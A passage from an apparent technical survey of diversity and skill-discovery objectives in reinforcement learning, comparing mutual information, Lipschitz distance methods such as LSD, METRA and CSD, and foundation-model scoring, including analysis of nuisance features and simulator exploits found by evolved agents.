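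The objective has also done badly when combined with a task reward. Fu and colleagues tested Kumar and colleagues' method, which adds a mutual information bonus for policies with near-optimal returns, on the three football scenarios from the previous section. Its four policies used 1.3 distinct passing routes with three attackers, 1.3 in the counterattack and 1.0 from the corner kick. Four training runs with no diversity reward produced more distinct routes in all three scenarios.

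This comparison puts mutual information at a slight disadvantage. Separate runs train separate networks, which can differ by chance, while Kumar and colleagues' method trains a single network with a code. In the corner-kick scenario, its bonus may also have been off much of the time. Fu and colleagues set the threshold for receiving the bonus at 0.72, apparently meaning a 72% win rate, and the trained policies won only 67% of their games.

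### The same problem in state occupancy

For two equally likely skills, the mutual information between skill code and state is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the previous section, applied to state occupancies instead of action probabilities. It reaches its maximum, log 2, when the skills have no states in common, even if one skill's states are very close to the other's. Other measures that compare only how often policies visit each state also ignore the distance between states.

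Fu and colleagues give an example using policies 3, 4 and 5 in their five-by-five grid. Policies 3 and 4 both tend to stay near the top edge, while policy 5 takes a more distant route, so most people would say that policy 3 is more like policy 4 than like policy 5. But policy 3 shares no cells with policy 4 or policy 5 along the way, so an occupancy measure can rate it as equally different from both.

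The routes from the introduction show this in numbers. The table compares the route along the top and right edges with two others.

| Measure | Second row, then fourth column | Left edge, then bottom edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time in cells the first route never visits | 7/9 | 7/9 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence between occupancies | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Distance between states, step by step | 3.7 | 9.4 |

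The last row uses one of Fu and colleagues' measures, the straight-line distance between two routes when each route's positions are joined into a single list of coordinates. Only this measure distinguishes the neighbouring route from the one around the opposite edge.

### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' repair, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), starts from a version of the mutual information objective that uses only the first state s₀ and the last state s_T of an episode. A learned function φ turns each state into a point in the space of codes, and the classifier's prediction is the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). The lower bound is then, up to a constant, the average of:

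> −½ ‖z − (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))‖²

Multiplying out the square gives two terms that depend on the policy:

> (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z − ½ ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖²

The first term is large when the displacement is long and points in the direction of the code. The second penalises long displacements. LSD keeps only the first term.

This alone isn't enough, since φ could make the displacement as long as it liked by multiplying everything by a huge number. LSD therefore requires φ never to stretch distances:

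> maximise the average of (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

A function that maps states to codes is 1-Lipschitz if the distance between two codes is never greater than the distance between their states. Under this constraint, a policy can move far in the space of codes only by moving far in the space of states.

Suppose the two codes for the robot on the track are −1 and +1. If the skills stop one centimetre (0.01 metres) either side of the start, φ can multiply positions by 100 to match the codes exactly. If they stop ten metres either side, φ can divide by 10 to do the same, so the original bound gives both pairs of skills the same score. Under LSD's constraint, the best φ leaves positions unchanged, so the pairs score 0.01 and 10.

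The total displacement is the sum of the displacements at each step, so LSD can pay the agent as it goes:

> reward at step t = (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z

With a fixed list of skills, a careless choice of codes creates a new degenerate solution. If two skills have the obvious codes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent can travel to the same faraway place under both while φ records the distance in its first coordinate. The first skill then earns the full distance and the second earns nothing, so the average reward is half the distance even though the skills are identical. Park and colleagues prevent this by using codes that average to zero, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that two identical skills earn zero on average.

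On Ant, LSD learned to travel far from the start in almost every direction. Park and colleagues counted how many one-by-one squares the robot visited over 200 episodes, and LSD covered more than any of the six earlier methods. LSD optimises something close to this measure, so its good score is less impressive than it looks. Removing any one of its three ingredients (the product with z, the difference in φ, or the constraint) cut the coverage drastically. Adding the constraint to DIAYN's reward didn't produce large movements, because that reward has no term that grows with distance.

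### Measuring how far apart two policies are

LSD makes each skill travel far from its own starting point, and the codes send the skills in different directions. Fu and colleagues instead measure the distance between two policies directly:

> D(π₁, π₂) = the average of g(d(s, s′)) over pairs of states

Here, s is a state that policy 1 visits, s′ is a state that policy 2 visits, d is the distance between them, and g is a function that rescales the distance. The user also has to decide how to pair the states, and Fu and colleagues use two ways of pairing them.

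The kernel version compares each state s of the new policy with all the states s′ that the old policy visited. In an episode of H steps, the reward for visiting s is:

> −(1/H) · average over s′ of exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2σ²)

The exponential is the similarity rating from the previous section, so the agent loses reward when it goes close to where the old policy went. The parameter σ sets what counts as close. With the football setting, the exponential is 0.37 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.002 at a distance of 0.5. Beyond that, moving further away earns almost no extra reward, so this version is again insensitive to the size of the difference, but only at large distances.

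The Wasserstein version has no such limit. The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least total work needed to turn one pile of earth into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance. The piles here are the two policies' state occupancies. Fu and colleagues compute it with a learned scoring function f:

> reward for s = (1/H) · (f(s) − average of f(s′)), with f chosen to make the total as large as possible

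The function f has to be 1-Lipschitz, like φ in LSD. It is trained to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to the old policy's, but two states' scores can differ greatly only if the states are far apart.

In practice, the unlimited Wasserstein version isn't always better. It found more strategies among ten football policies (5.7 against 4.3), but the kernel version did slightly better in the counterattack and on both StarCraft maps.

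Both versions also need a distance threshold. Fu and colleagues trained two policies without any diversity reward, measured the distance between them, and set the threshold at 1.2 or 1.4 times that distance. This ties the threshold to the ordinary variation between training runs, so small differences that arise by chance don't meet it.

### Which distance?

A distance-based reward favours behaviour that changes the state variables most. On Ant, the two position coordinates can grow much further than any joint angle, so LSD with continuous codes learned almost only locomotion. Park and colleagues found that φ had almost no correlation with the leg joint angles. With codes of three to five dimensions, the robot still mainly moved across the ground, and some skills moved it in the same direction as others.

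LSD with a fixed list of 16 skills did better. It learned five ways of moving, six rotations, three poses and two flips. Park and colleagues attribute this to the way its codes contrast each skill with the rest.

The measured difference also depends on the choice of units. Recording an angle in degrees instead of radians multiplies every difference in that angle by about 57. Park and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each variable by how much it varies under random actions, but they acknowledge that the reachable range of the rescaled variables still influences which skills LSD learns. A distance-based reward can also favour changing a variable that has nothing to do with the task.

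Camera images are harder still, because the straight-line distance between the pixel values of two images may be a poor measure of what has changed in the scene. In the METRA experiments, Park and colleagues found that LSD learned to walk from state variables but failed to learn locomotion from images.

METRA therefore measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. This number doesn't depend on units or on how the state is described. METRA uses the same reward as LSD, but requires φ to place consecutive states at most 1 apart. Of the methods tested, only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around using images as input, although the experiments used coloured floors so that the agent could work out where it was.

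Measuring difference by counting steps also has limits. An agent may need one step to fall off a ledge and fifty to climb back, but the distance in METRA's learned space is the same in both directions and can't exceed the smaller number. METRA would therefore place the top and bottom of the ledge close together. A state that takes many steps to reach also isn't necessarily interesting.

Other methods use different distances. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that turns states into text and compares the descriptions, so that skills should differ in meaning. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists another distance, which reflects how controllable a change is. All of these methods can detect large differences, but someone still has to decide what counts as large.

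### Can mutual information still work?

Laskin and colleagues blame earlier methods' estimators rather than mutual information itself. On a summary score for 12 tasks, where an expert scores 1, CIC scored 0.77 and DIAYN scored 0.40. But CIC's reward estimates only H(S), the variety of state changes, from distances between neighbouring points in a learned representation. The full objective, H(S) − H(S | Z), doesn't depend on scale because any rescaling changes both terms by the same amount. Rewarding H(S) alone removes this cancellation, so CIC's success is weak evidence for the full objective.

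The strongest defence is *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024), which shows that METRA learns φ in much the same way as a method that maximises mutual information. On Ant, training φ on a lower bound for mutual information worked just as well. The paper's simplified method, CSF, roughly matched METRA across six simulated environments.

However, CSF uses the mutual information bound only to train φ. The full bound for a step with displacement v = φ(s′) − φ(s) is:

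> v · z − log( average over all codes z′ of exp(v · z′) )

CSF rewards the policy with only the first term and omits the second, which Zheng and colleagues call an anti-exploration term. If the codes are −1 and +1, a displacement of 1 in the right direction scores 0.57 under the full formula, and a displacement of 10 scores 0.69 (log 2). Without the second term, they score 1 and 10. LSD makes essentially the same change when it drops its penalty on long displacements. When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back into the reward, CSF failed to discover skills.

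In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical explanation for CSF's success. They prove that, under certain conditions, φ recovers the true state of the environment up to a linear transformation, even if the agent sees only images. In experiments, φ matched the true state closely, but with images it matched changes between consecutive states less well.

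This supports mutual information as an objective for learning useful representations, but is weaker evidence that it produces useful skills. The proof assumes that state changes are all the same size and point in every direction equally often. A robot that only poses doesn't obviously meet that condition. Reizinger and colleagues also note that estimating mutual information is generally not enough to learn a useful representation without further assumptions.

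Work from 2026 hasn't settled on one approach. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats the criticism that maximising mutual information doesn't encourage exploration and may produce static behaviour. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) still uses the objective, in the form H(S) − H(S | Z), with methods that explicitly optimise H(S) to improve exploration. *UpSkill* (2026) applies mutual information to language models so that different codes produce different responses to the same problem.

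*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses mutual information only to sort movements into separate skills that a human player can select. The paper acknowledges that maximising mutual information does not favour meaningful behaviour over arbitrary motion that a classifier can recognise, so it relies on competitive games to make the agent learn useful movements.

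## Variation in features and states that do not bear on the task

Distance-based measures give low scores to tiny differences, but they can give high scores to large differences that have nothing to do with the task. Policies may differ in a nuisance feature, which is a part of the state that can vary without bearing on the task, such as the background of a camera image, or the position of a robot's arms when the user only cares how it walks. Policies may also differ in what they do at idle moments, such as after they have won. Some measures also compare what policies would do in states they never visit, where the choice of action does not affect the reward they earn.

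### Why distance doesn't help with nuisance features

The straight-line distance between two states adds up the squared differences in every feature:

> d(s, s′)² = (difference in feature 1)² + (difference in feature 2)² + …

The formula does not account for whether a feature matters. Suppose two gaits differ by 0.3 radians in the angle of a leg, while an arm can either hang down or point up, a difference of about 3 radians. Changing only the gait then produces a policy 0.3 away from the original, while changing only the arm position produces one about 3 away. Training to increase the distance between policies therefore favours raising an arm over finding a new gait. An occupancy measure that ignores distance could score both changes equally, so using distance makes the problem worse in this case.

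Fu and colleagues had a similar problem when they evaluated football policies. They first measured the diversity of each set of policies by its state entropy, roughly how widely the visited states are spread out. In one comparison, four ordinary training runs that kept passing to the same player scored 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for SIPO, which had found four distinct passing strategies. The score depended heavily on where the players stood when they shot and hardly changed with an extra pass, so Fu and colleagues switched to counting passing routes.

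### The noisy-TV problem

Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their distance measure has this weakness. If the state contains many irrelevant features, SIPO may find policies that differ only in those features and look much the same. They compare this to the noisy-TV problem and add that measures based on actions or state occupancy don't solve it either.

The noisy-TV problem comes from research on curiosity, where an agent earns a reward for seeing things it failed to predict. This normally makes the agent explore, because unfamiliar places are hard to predict until the agent has seen them enough. But a television that shows random static never becomes predictable, so the agent can stand in front of it and collect rewards forever. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, tests for this in a simple grid game, using a version in which the agent operates the television. Dropping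 an object, an otherwise useless action, fills part of the image with new random content, so the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

The comparison with diversity training is inexact because a curious agent is rewarded for finding something unpredictable, while a diversity reward requires a difference between policies. Static doesn't make one policy different from another if it looks the same on average whatever the agent does. If the television instead had two channels that each showed a still picture, a curious agent would soon stop earning reward from watching. But two policies trained to differ could each leave the television on a different channel, and their images would then differ at every step. So the nuisance features that diversity training most readily exploits are probably the ones the agent can control.

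### A test with random inputs

Fu and colleagues tested the Wasserstein-distance version of SIPO with irrelevant inputs in the three-attacker football scenario. The distance normally uses the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. They doubled this input to 36 numbers by adding a random number for each real one. SIPO found 3.0 distinct strategies out of four with or without the random numbers, and also with the game's full 115-number observation. They conclude that the learned scoring function can filter out irrelevant inputs to some extent.

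This is weak evidence, mainly because a failure would have been hard to detect. If the random numbers had made the diversity reward useless, the result might have dropped only from 3.0 to 2.7, the average for ordinary training, and three runs are too few to reliably detect a drop that small.

The random numbers were also a fairly harmless nuisance feature because the players couldn't influence them. Their distribution was the same under every policy, so they added nothing to the true Wasserstein distance between two policies. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen with features the agent can change, such as a lamp or television it can operate.

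The kernel version of SIPO, which Fu and colleagues didn't test this way, could have more trouble with random inputs. Its similarity rating falls quickly with distance, and random inputs add distance even between two visits to the same position. With the football setting, 18 independent, normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 0.2 would divide the average similarity by about two million. The reward would then be close to zero for every policy, whether or not it behaved differently from earlier ones.

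The proportion of irrelevant inputs probably matters too. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) added distractors to simulated robot tasks and trained a standard algorithm on the full state. With 24 real features, the algorithm's return held up with 50 distractors but dropped sharply with 100. With only 6 real features, its return collapsed with 50. The ratio of distractors to real features predicted failure better than the number of distractors did. These experiments measured task return, not diversity, but they suggest that one random number per real feature is a mild test.

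Noise can also affect the features that do matter. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion*, Rho, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to leap, climb and crawl past obstacles. They added a diversity reward to the task reward so that the robot would try different movements. Too much noise in the robot's observations made training unstable. They explain that the diversity reward depends on telling newly visited states apart, and noise can hide the differences. They therefore trained with little noise first, then for another 5,000 steps with more noise before using the policy on a real robot. They don't report measurements of the instability, so it's unclear how much noise is too much.

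### Choosing the features by hand

The obvious fix is to leave nuisance features out of the diversity measure, as Fu and colleagues recommend. In StarCraft, for example, they used the states of the agent's own units and left out the enemy's.

Skill discovery methods often use the x-y prior, which restricts the classifier's input to the robot's position on the ground. With it, DIAYN and DADS learn to travel on Ant instead of posing. But the classifier can no longer detect flips or rotations, so skills earn no reward for them. In their paper on LSD, Park and colleagues criticise the prior for this and for requiring someone to choose the features. Their own method travelled further on Ant without the prior than the earlier methods did with it. In their robot arm experiments, however, they too restricted the diversity objective, using only the state of the object on the table, to match the information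 available to a competing method.

Rho and colleagues also list hand-picked features as a limitation of their locomotion method. They chose body height for climbing and crawling, and forward velocity for leaping. Their hardest task was a wall-jump, in which the robot runs, jumps, kicks off a vertical wall and lands. The task reward was higher when the robot's body followed a path drawn by the user. With this reward alone, the robot followed the path to the wall and crashed into it back first, for a return of about 5.0. Rho and colleagues saw that the robot needed to turn its body, so they added a diversity reward for orientation. The robot then completed the jump, with a return of 9.5.

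This is a good result for diversity training, but it also shows how much information the choice of features can contain. Knowing that orientation mattered is a large part of solving the wall-jump. The baseline had no diversity reward, so the comparison doesn't show whether a reward covering all the features would have worked.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) avoids choosing a single set of features by training each skill to change one state variable and disturb the others as little as possible. These skills reached three times as many states as ordinary ones for the same number of skill executions. However, the method needs a state already divided into separate variables, which a camera image doesn't provide. It also doesn't identify which variables matter, so one of the skills could be switching a lamp on and off.

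### Rewarding changes that are hard to make

The robot arm is a good example of why researchers resorted to choosing features. The state includes the positions of both the gripper and the object, so moving the gripper ten centimetres through the air counts as much as pushing the object ten centimetres. Moving the gripper is much easier to learn. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, therefore give more weight to changes that the agent cannot yet make easily. Their method, CSD, uses the same reward as LSD but changes the distance in its constraint:

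> ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ d(s, s′), where d(s, s′) increases with −log p(s′ | s)

Here p(s′ | s) is how likely the agent's current skills are to lead from state s to state s′ in one step. A model estimates this by predicting the next state and how much each feature usually deviates from the prediction. The distance is then:

> d(s, s′) = sum over features of (deviation from the prediction)² / (usual variance)

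Suppose the gripper usually deviates by 5 centimetres and the object by 0.1 centimetres. A deviation of 5 centimetres then counts as (5 / 5)² = 1 for the gripper and (5 / 0.1)² = 2,500 for the object. Once the agent has learned to push the object, the object's usual deviation grows, so the same deviation counts for less. The agent then gains more from learning something else.

Park and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks in which an arm could push an object, slide it or pick it up. No method received a task reward or a hint about which features to use. CSD learned to move the object in all three, while LSD, DIAYN and DADS mainly moved the arm. In a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle, each method learned 16 skills. The table shows the average number of tasks each method's skills could complete over eight runs.

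| Method | Kitchen tasks out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| CSD | 10 |
| DIAYN | 4 |
| LSD | 2 |
| DADS | 0 |

The weights also changed as intended during training. After about 4,000 episodes, CSD assigned a large distance to opening a sliding cabinet. This distance fell once the agent could open the cabinet, and the agent then learned to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

CSD's success seems to come from its learned distance rather than from putting the features on a more sensible scale, at least on these tasks. To test this, Park and colleagues rescaled LSD's features in two ways, one based on how much each feature varied under random actions and the other on how much it changed from step to step during training. Neither version learned to move the object.

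CSD without any chosen features did about as well on most object-moving tasks as the best earlier method did when it saw only the object's coordinates. When CSD was also restricted to those coordinates, it improved further and learned to pick up the object in all eight runs, compared with three of eight for LSD.

CSD's main problem is that a change can be difficult without being relevant. A lamp switch in an awkward corner would get more weight than one within easy reach, though neither matters to a user who wants different ways of moving a kettle. If the user wants different arm movements, CSD is counterproductive because it learns to discount them. Park and colleagues didn't test CSD on camera images, and they note that it may miss slow movements because it still prefers large changes.

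Other methods try to identify what the agent controls and discard the rest. *Discovering What You Can Control* intervenes on the agent's actions and checks which features change. As the number of distractors rose to 100, an agent trained on the selected features continued to perform close to one that received only the real features. This method would filter out random static but not the lamp, because the agent controls the lamp.

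Such filters can also remove features that matter to the task. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) studies features that the agent can neither control nor predict but needs in order to choose the best action. A traffic light that changes at random would be an example. The paper finds that methods which suppress distractors by focusing on what is controllable or predictable also suppress these features. A diversity measure that ignores them could fail to distinguish a policy that stops at red lights from one that stops at random.

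### Comparing descriptions

Language models offer another way to specify what matters. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, measure the distance between two states as follows:

1. A fixed rule turns each state into a sentence listing its coordinates.
2. A language model reads the sentence and a prompt from the user, then writes a description of the state.
3. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning.
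4. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so identical descriptions are at distance 0.

The method, LGSD, uses this distance in the same kind of constraint as CSD. If the arm moves but the description stays the same, the agent gets no reward for the movement.

Rho and colleagues tested LGSD on a robot arm that started as far from an object as possible. After training, its skills moved the object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the best of five earlier methods. LSD, CSD and METRA learned to manipulate the object, but DIAYN and DADS didn't. The LSD result conflicts slightly with CSD's experiments, where LSD mostly ignored the object. The two studies used different simulated arms and simulators, so how badly a plain distance measure does may depend on the set-up.

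The comparison between LGSD and the other methods isn't quite fair, because LGSD's prompt contained a lot of human knowledge. It called for the distance between the gripper and the object until the object had moved, and for the object's x and y coordinates after that. This is feature selection by hand, written in English, and it usefully changes the features as the agent makes progress. The other methods received all 16 numbers in the state without this guidance. A fairer test would have given them the same features in the same order.

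The prompt makes feature selection easier to use. By rewriting it, Rho and colleagues could get a four-legged robot to explore only the northern or only the southern half of a plane. But the user still has to know what to ask for. The distance also depends on how the embedding model represents numbers in a sentence, and descriptions of nearby positions won't necessarily have similar embeddings.

### Idle moments

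Even with a perfect choice of features, policies can still differ at times that don't matter. In the five-by-five grid, suppose an episode lasts 100 time steps and the agent gets its reward when it first reaches the far corner. The shortest route takes up the first nine time steps, including the start, which leaves 91 in which the agent's actions don't affect its reward.

Two policies could follow the same route to the far corner, after which one stays there and the other walks up to the top right corner and stays there. They are 3.6 cells apart on average over the episode. Two policies that go around opposite edges of the grid and both stop at the far corner are only 0.23 cells apart on average, because they are in the same place for the remaining 91 steps. The first pair scores about 16 times as high as the second, even though both of its policies solve the task in the same way. A near-optimality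 constraint has no effect, since all of these policies have a perfect return.

This grid example is hypothetical, but idle moments can also occur during play. A state-based measure ignores the random button presses of the idle football player from earlier, but can count a pointless run to another part of the field as a new strategy.

A simple repair is to end the episode as soon as the agent succeeds. Fu and colleagues did this in a small navigation task, where an agent had to reach one of several landmarks. They also compared only the final states, so wandering on the way couldn't increase the distance between policies either. But this comparison treats two very different routes to the same landmark as identical. Ending the episode also works only if the designer can recognise when the agent has succeeded, which is harder in a task like walking, where the agent earns rewards continuously.

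### States a policy never visits

A policy specifies what to do in every state, including states it never reaches. Differences between policies in those unreached states do not affect measures based on visited states, but they may affect a measure that compares actions, depending on which states it uses for the comparison.

In the grid, one of the action measures from earlier gives the two diagonal policies a distance of √7, or about 2.6, because they act differently in seven of the 25 cells. The same measure gives a distance of √16, or 4, for two policies that follow the same nine-cell route but choose different actions in the other 16 cells. Anyone watching this second pair would see no difference, yet the distance between them is larger than the distance between two policies that take different routes.

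Parker-Holder and colleagues compare policies in this general way in DvD. They describe a policy by the actions it chooses in a finite set of states S:

> φ(π) = { π(· | s) for every s in S }

If S contains every state and the policies are deterministic, two policies have matching descriptions only if they choose the same action in every state. This property is mathematically sensible, but it makes differences in unreachable states count as much as differences in reachable ones.

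Parker-Holder and colleagues use 20 states drawn at random from those seen in the previous round of training, and periodically draw new ones. The sample excludes states that no policy in the set has reached, but it can include states that only some of them reach. Suppose one policy goes left at a fork and another goes right. A third policy could follow the same route as the first, yet the two could still differ in the actions they would choose in every state sampled from the right-hand branch, which neither visits.

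Parker-Holder and colleagues tested whether the choice of states matters by varying how many they used and, with 20 states, how they selected them. One alternative selected states that were unfamiliar to a separately trained model, and another favoured states that differed from one another. They used two simple tasks, moving a point around a walled-in area and making a robot swim, with five runs each. The choice made little difference. The point always got around the walled-in area, and the swimmer's return was always above 300.

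This is reassuring for anyone who uses diversity to find one good policy, but the test measured only the return of the best policy in each set. A set with one good policy and several near-copies would have passed, so we can't tell from this result whether the choice of states affects how many different behaviours the method finds.

Comparing policies only in states they both visit would remove the free actions, but it would also miss real differences. Two routes that split at the first step may share no other state until the goal, which leaves almost nowhere to compare them. This restriction would also discard evidence about what each policy would do in a new situation, which matters when inferring the goal an agent has learned.

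## Exploiting the environment

Ordinary policies never visit states that require a simulator bug or an extreme kind of movement, such as travelling by somersault. A policy that reaches one of these states is far from all the ordinary policies, so a distance-based diversity measure gives it a high score. Agents also exploit bugs when they aren't rewarded for being different, because a bug can be the easiest way to collect task reward. A better diversity measure won't remove this second cause.

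### Why strange states score well

Novelty search is an evolutionary method that makes randomly altered copies of a population of policies and favours those whose behaviour is most unusual. As *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (2013) explains, a policy's score is the average distance from its behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier ones. Policies in sparsely filled regions of behaviour space therefore tend to score highest.

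Suppose the behaviour is a robot's final position in a ten-metre corridor, k is 3, and the archive holds one policy for each metre mark from 0 to 10. A new policy that stops at 4.5 metres has neighbours 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 metres away, so it scores 0.83. No policy that stops inside the corridor can score more than 1. A policy that slips through the end wall and stops at 50 metres has neighbours 40, 41 and 42 metres away, so it scores 41. Once that policy is in the archive, a copy of it still scores 27, and a policy that reaches 100 metres scores 77. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) remarks that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and a hole in the wall makes the corridor such a domain.

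How strongly a method encourages a policy to exploit a glitch depends on how the method measures diversity. Suppose a glitch carries a robot 50 metres beyond a wall in a single step. A classifier's reward has a maximum, so it increases little as the robot goes further beyond the wall. LSD could reward the full 50 metres. METRA would count the step as a distance of at most 1, because it measures distance in steps.

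### Exploits from maximising reward

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. Many of the exploits it describes come from algorithms that maximised a task score, with no reward for diversity.

Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator calculated movement with a simple method whose errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures exploited these errors by twitching small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

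Another researcher, Feldt, evolved software to control the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. Almost immediately, the algorithm produced controllers that appeared near-perfect. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

In the third example, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved an agent to play the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game kept awarding points without advancing. This raised the highest score by any algorithm from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

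A near-optimality constraint would make the *Q\*bert* problem worse. If the best known return is a million and every policy has to reach 90% of it, the constraint excludes every policy that plays the game properly. A diversity reward could then produce only different ways of using the bug.

### Exploits from seeking diversity

Few documented cases involve diversity pressure leading a search to a simulator bug. Two of the stories collected by Lehman and colleagues involve a diversity-seeking algorithm called MAP-Elites, but neither describes a fault in the simulated physics. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into a grid of cells and keeps the best policy for each cell. It therefore combines diversity pressure, which fills new cells, with reward maximisation inside each cell.

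In one story, researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They then disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, expecting the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, MAP-Elites found ways to hit the box that forced the fingers open, so the gripper held the box and could carry it. This is a fairly clear effect of diversity pressure, because getting around the restriction let the arm move the box to more places.

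In the other story, researchers grouped a six-legged robot's gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and looked for the fastest gait in each cell. They thought no gait could fill the cell for zero foot contact, but MAP-Elites found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This met the condition because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, before the robot had turned over. The pressure for diversity had led the search to exploit a loophole in the scoring.

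Some policies appear successful only because of errors in evaluation. In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the best MAP-Elites policy for a one-legged hopping robot had a recorded score of 2,648.31. When the researchers watched the policy run, the robot hopped forward a few steps and fell over. They suggest that the policy entered the archive because of a single lucky episode, since MAP-Elites tested each policy only once before storing it. This could happen even in a perfect simulator if results vary between episodes.

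Few cases have been published, but that is only weak evidence that diversity pressure rarely finds bugs. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix a bug and carry on, and that the stories mostly spread by word of mouth. Their own collection contains "greatest hits" chosen from 90 submissions, so we can't use it to estimate how common either kind of exploit is.

### Robots that roll

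The best measurements are of extreme movement rather than bugs. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* reports that a simulated HalfCheetah robot trained with METRA rolled over about 50% of the time when the input was state variables, and that a similar robot flipped in more than 70% of episodes when the input was camera images. These results come from three training runs per method. The flipping doesn't necessarily reflect a fault in the simulated physics, but the researchers point out that it could damage a real robot.

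Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that METRA mostly learned to roll a four-legged robot around, while their own method learned to run and covered more ground. METRA's reward doesn't depend on how the robot travels, and rolling was not the best way to reach distant places. This suggests that METRA learned to roll because running was harder to learn.

It's also unclear how much of the rolling comes from diversity pressure. When Sims rewarded creatures only for their speed over land, some grew tall, fell over and somersaulted. An agent trained only to travel fast would be a useful comparison for METRA, but *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* doesn't include one.

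### Scoring states with a foundation model

The method proposed in that paper, FoG, keeps METRA's reward but multiplies it by a score for the new state s′:

> reward = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, where f(s′) = 1 if s′ is acceptable and α if it isn't

This is ordinary METRA when α = 1, but when α = 0 the agent gets no reward for moving into an unacceptable state, however far it travels.

The score comes from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. If the agent receives state variables, a language model writes a short program to compute the score. For HalfCheetah, the program classified the robot as flipped when the angle of its front tip was more than 90 degrees. If the agent receives images, CLIP, a model that matches images to text, checks whether each image is closer to a description of a robot flipping over or of one standing normally.

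Suppose a step of rolling earns a reward of 1 under METRA and a step of running earns 0.8. Running is then more rewarding only if α is below 0.8. In the experiments, raising α from 0 to 0.5 or 0.8 did lead to more flips.

The table compares FoG with other methods on the image-based robot. DoDont, by Kim and colleagues, learns its score from example videos. DoDont+ is a variant in which CLIP relabels the frames of those videos. FR-SAC uses CLIP's score as its only reward, with no reward for diversity.

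| Method | Flipping | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METRA | Over 70% of episodes | Wide |
| DoDont+ | 50% of episodes | Wide |
| DoDont | Over 35% of episodes | Wide |
| FoG | Minimal | Wide |
| LSD | Rare | Mostly static |
| FR-SAC | Rare | Mostly static |

A low flip rate alone does not show that a method succeeded, since LSD and FR-SAC rarely flipped because they barely moved. The other four methods covered similar amounts of ground, so METRA could have covered as much without flipping. Coverage is also a poor check on the repair. When the researchers randomly reversed FoG's scores, flips became more common, but coverage stayed at 29 until half the scores were reversed, when it fell only to 26.7.

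Setting α to 0 can be too strict. With this setting, a four-legged robot still flipped in some cases (fewer than 20%) and almost always stayed near its starting point. With α at 0.1, the flips disappeared and the robot explored much more. When trained to avoid both flipping and the right-hand side of the area, the two-legged robot learned only to avoid flipping. FoG also scores one state at a time, so it may miss behaviour that is unacceptable only as a sequence.

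### Learning from videos, and a new proxy fault

DoDont usually needs eight short videos, four of desirable and four of undesirable behaviour. It trains a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using pairs of consecutive images, then multiplies METRA's reward by the classifier's output. Kim and colleagues used videos of running as good examples and videos of rolling or flipping as bad ones, and both simulated robots learned to run and avoid the bad behaviour.

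They also tried a hand-written score, a reward for running minus a penalty for flipping. It worked poorly on the two-legged robot because normal running sometimes triggered the penalty. But a hand-written score worked very well when the only aim was to keep the robot out of one half of the area, an aim that is much easier to define.

In the FoG comparison, DoDont's classifier separated good videos from bad ones by floor colour, a nuisance feature, instead of by the robot's posture. The floor's colour varied from place to place because METRA needs this when it learns from images. The classifier had reached more than 97% accuracy in training, but it gave high scores to flips it hadn't seen before. It was meant to repair another proxy, but was itself faulty. A diversity reward makes this error more likely to cause trouble, because it sends the robot to places with floor colours that the videos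 may not cover.

Kim and colleagues had warned about this shortcut in their appendix. They avoided it in their own flipping experiments by giving state variables to the policy and plain-floor images to the classifier. The FoG researchers gave coloured images to both parts of DoDont so that all methods would work from the same input. DoDont's flip rate of over 35% is therefore a fair result for image-only training, but not for the method as Kim and colleagues recommend using it.

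### Learning from human preferences

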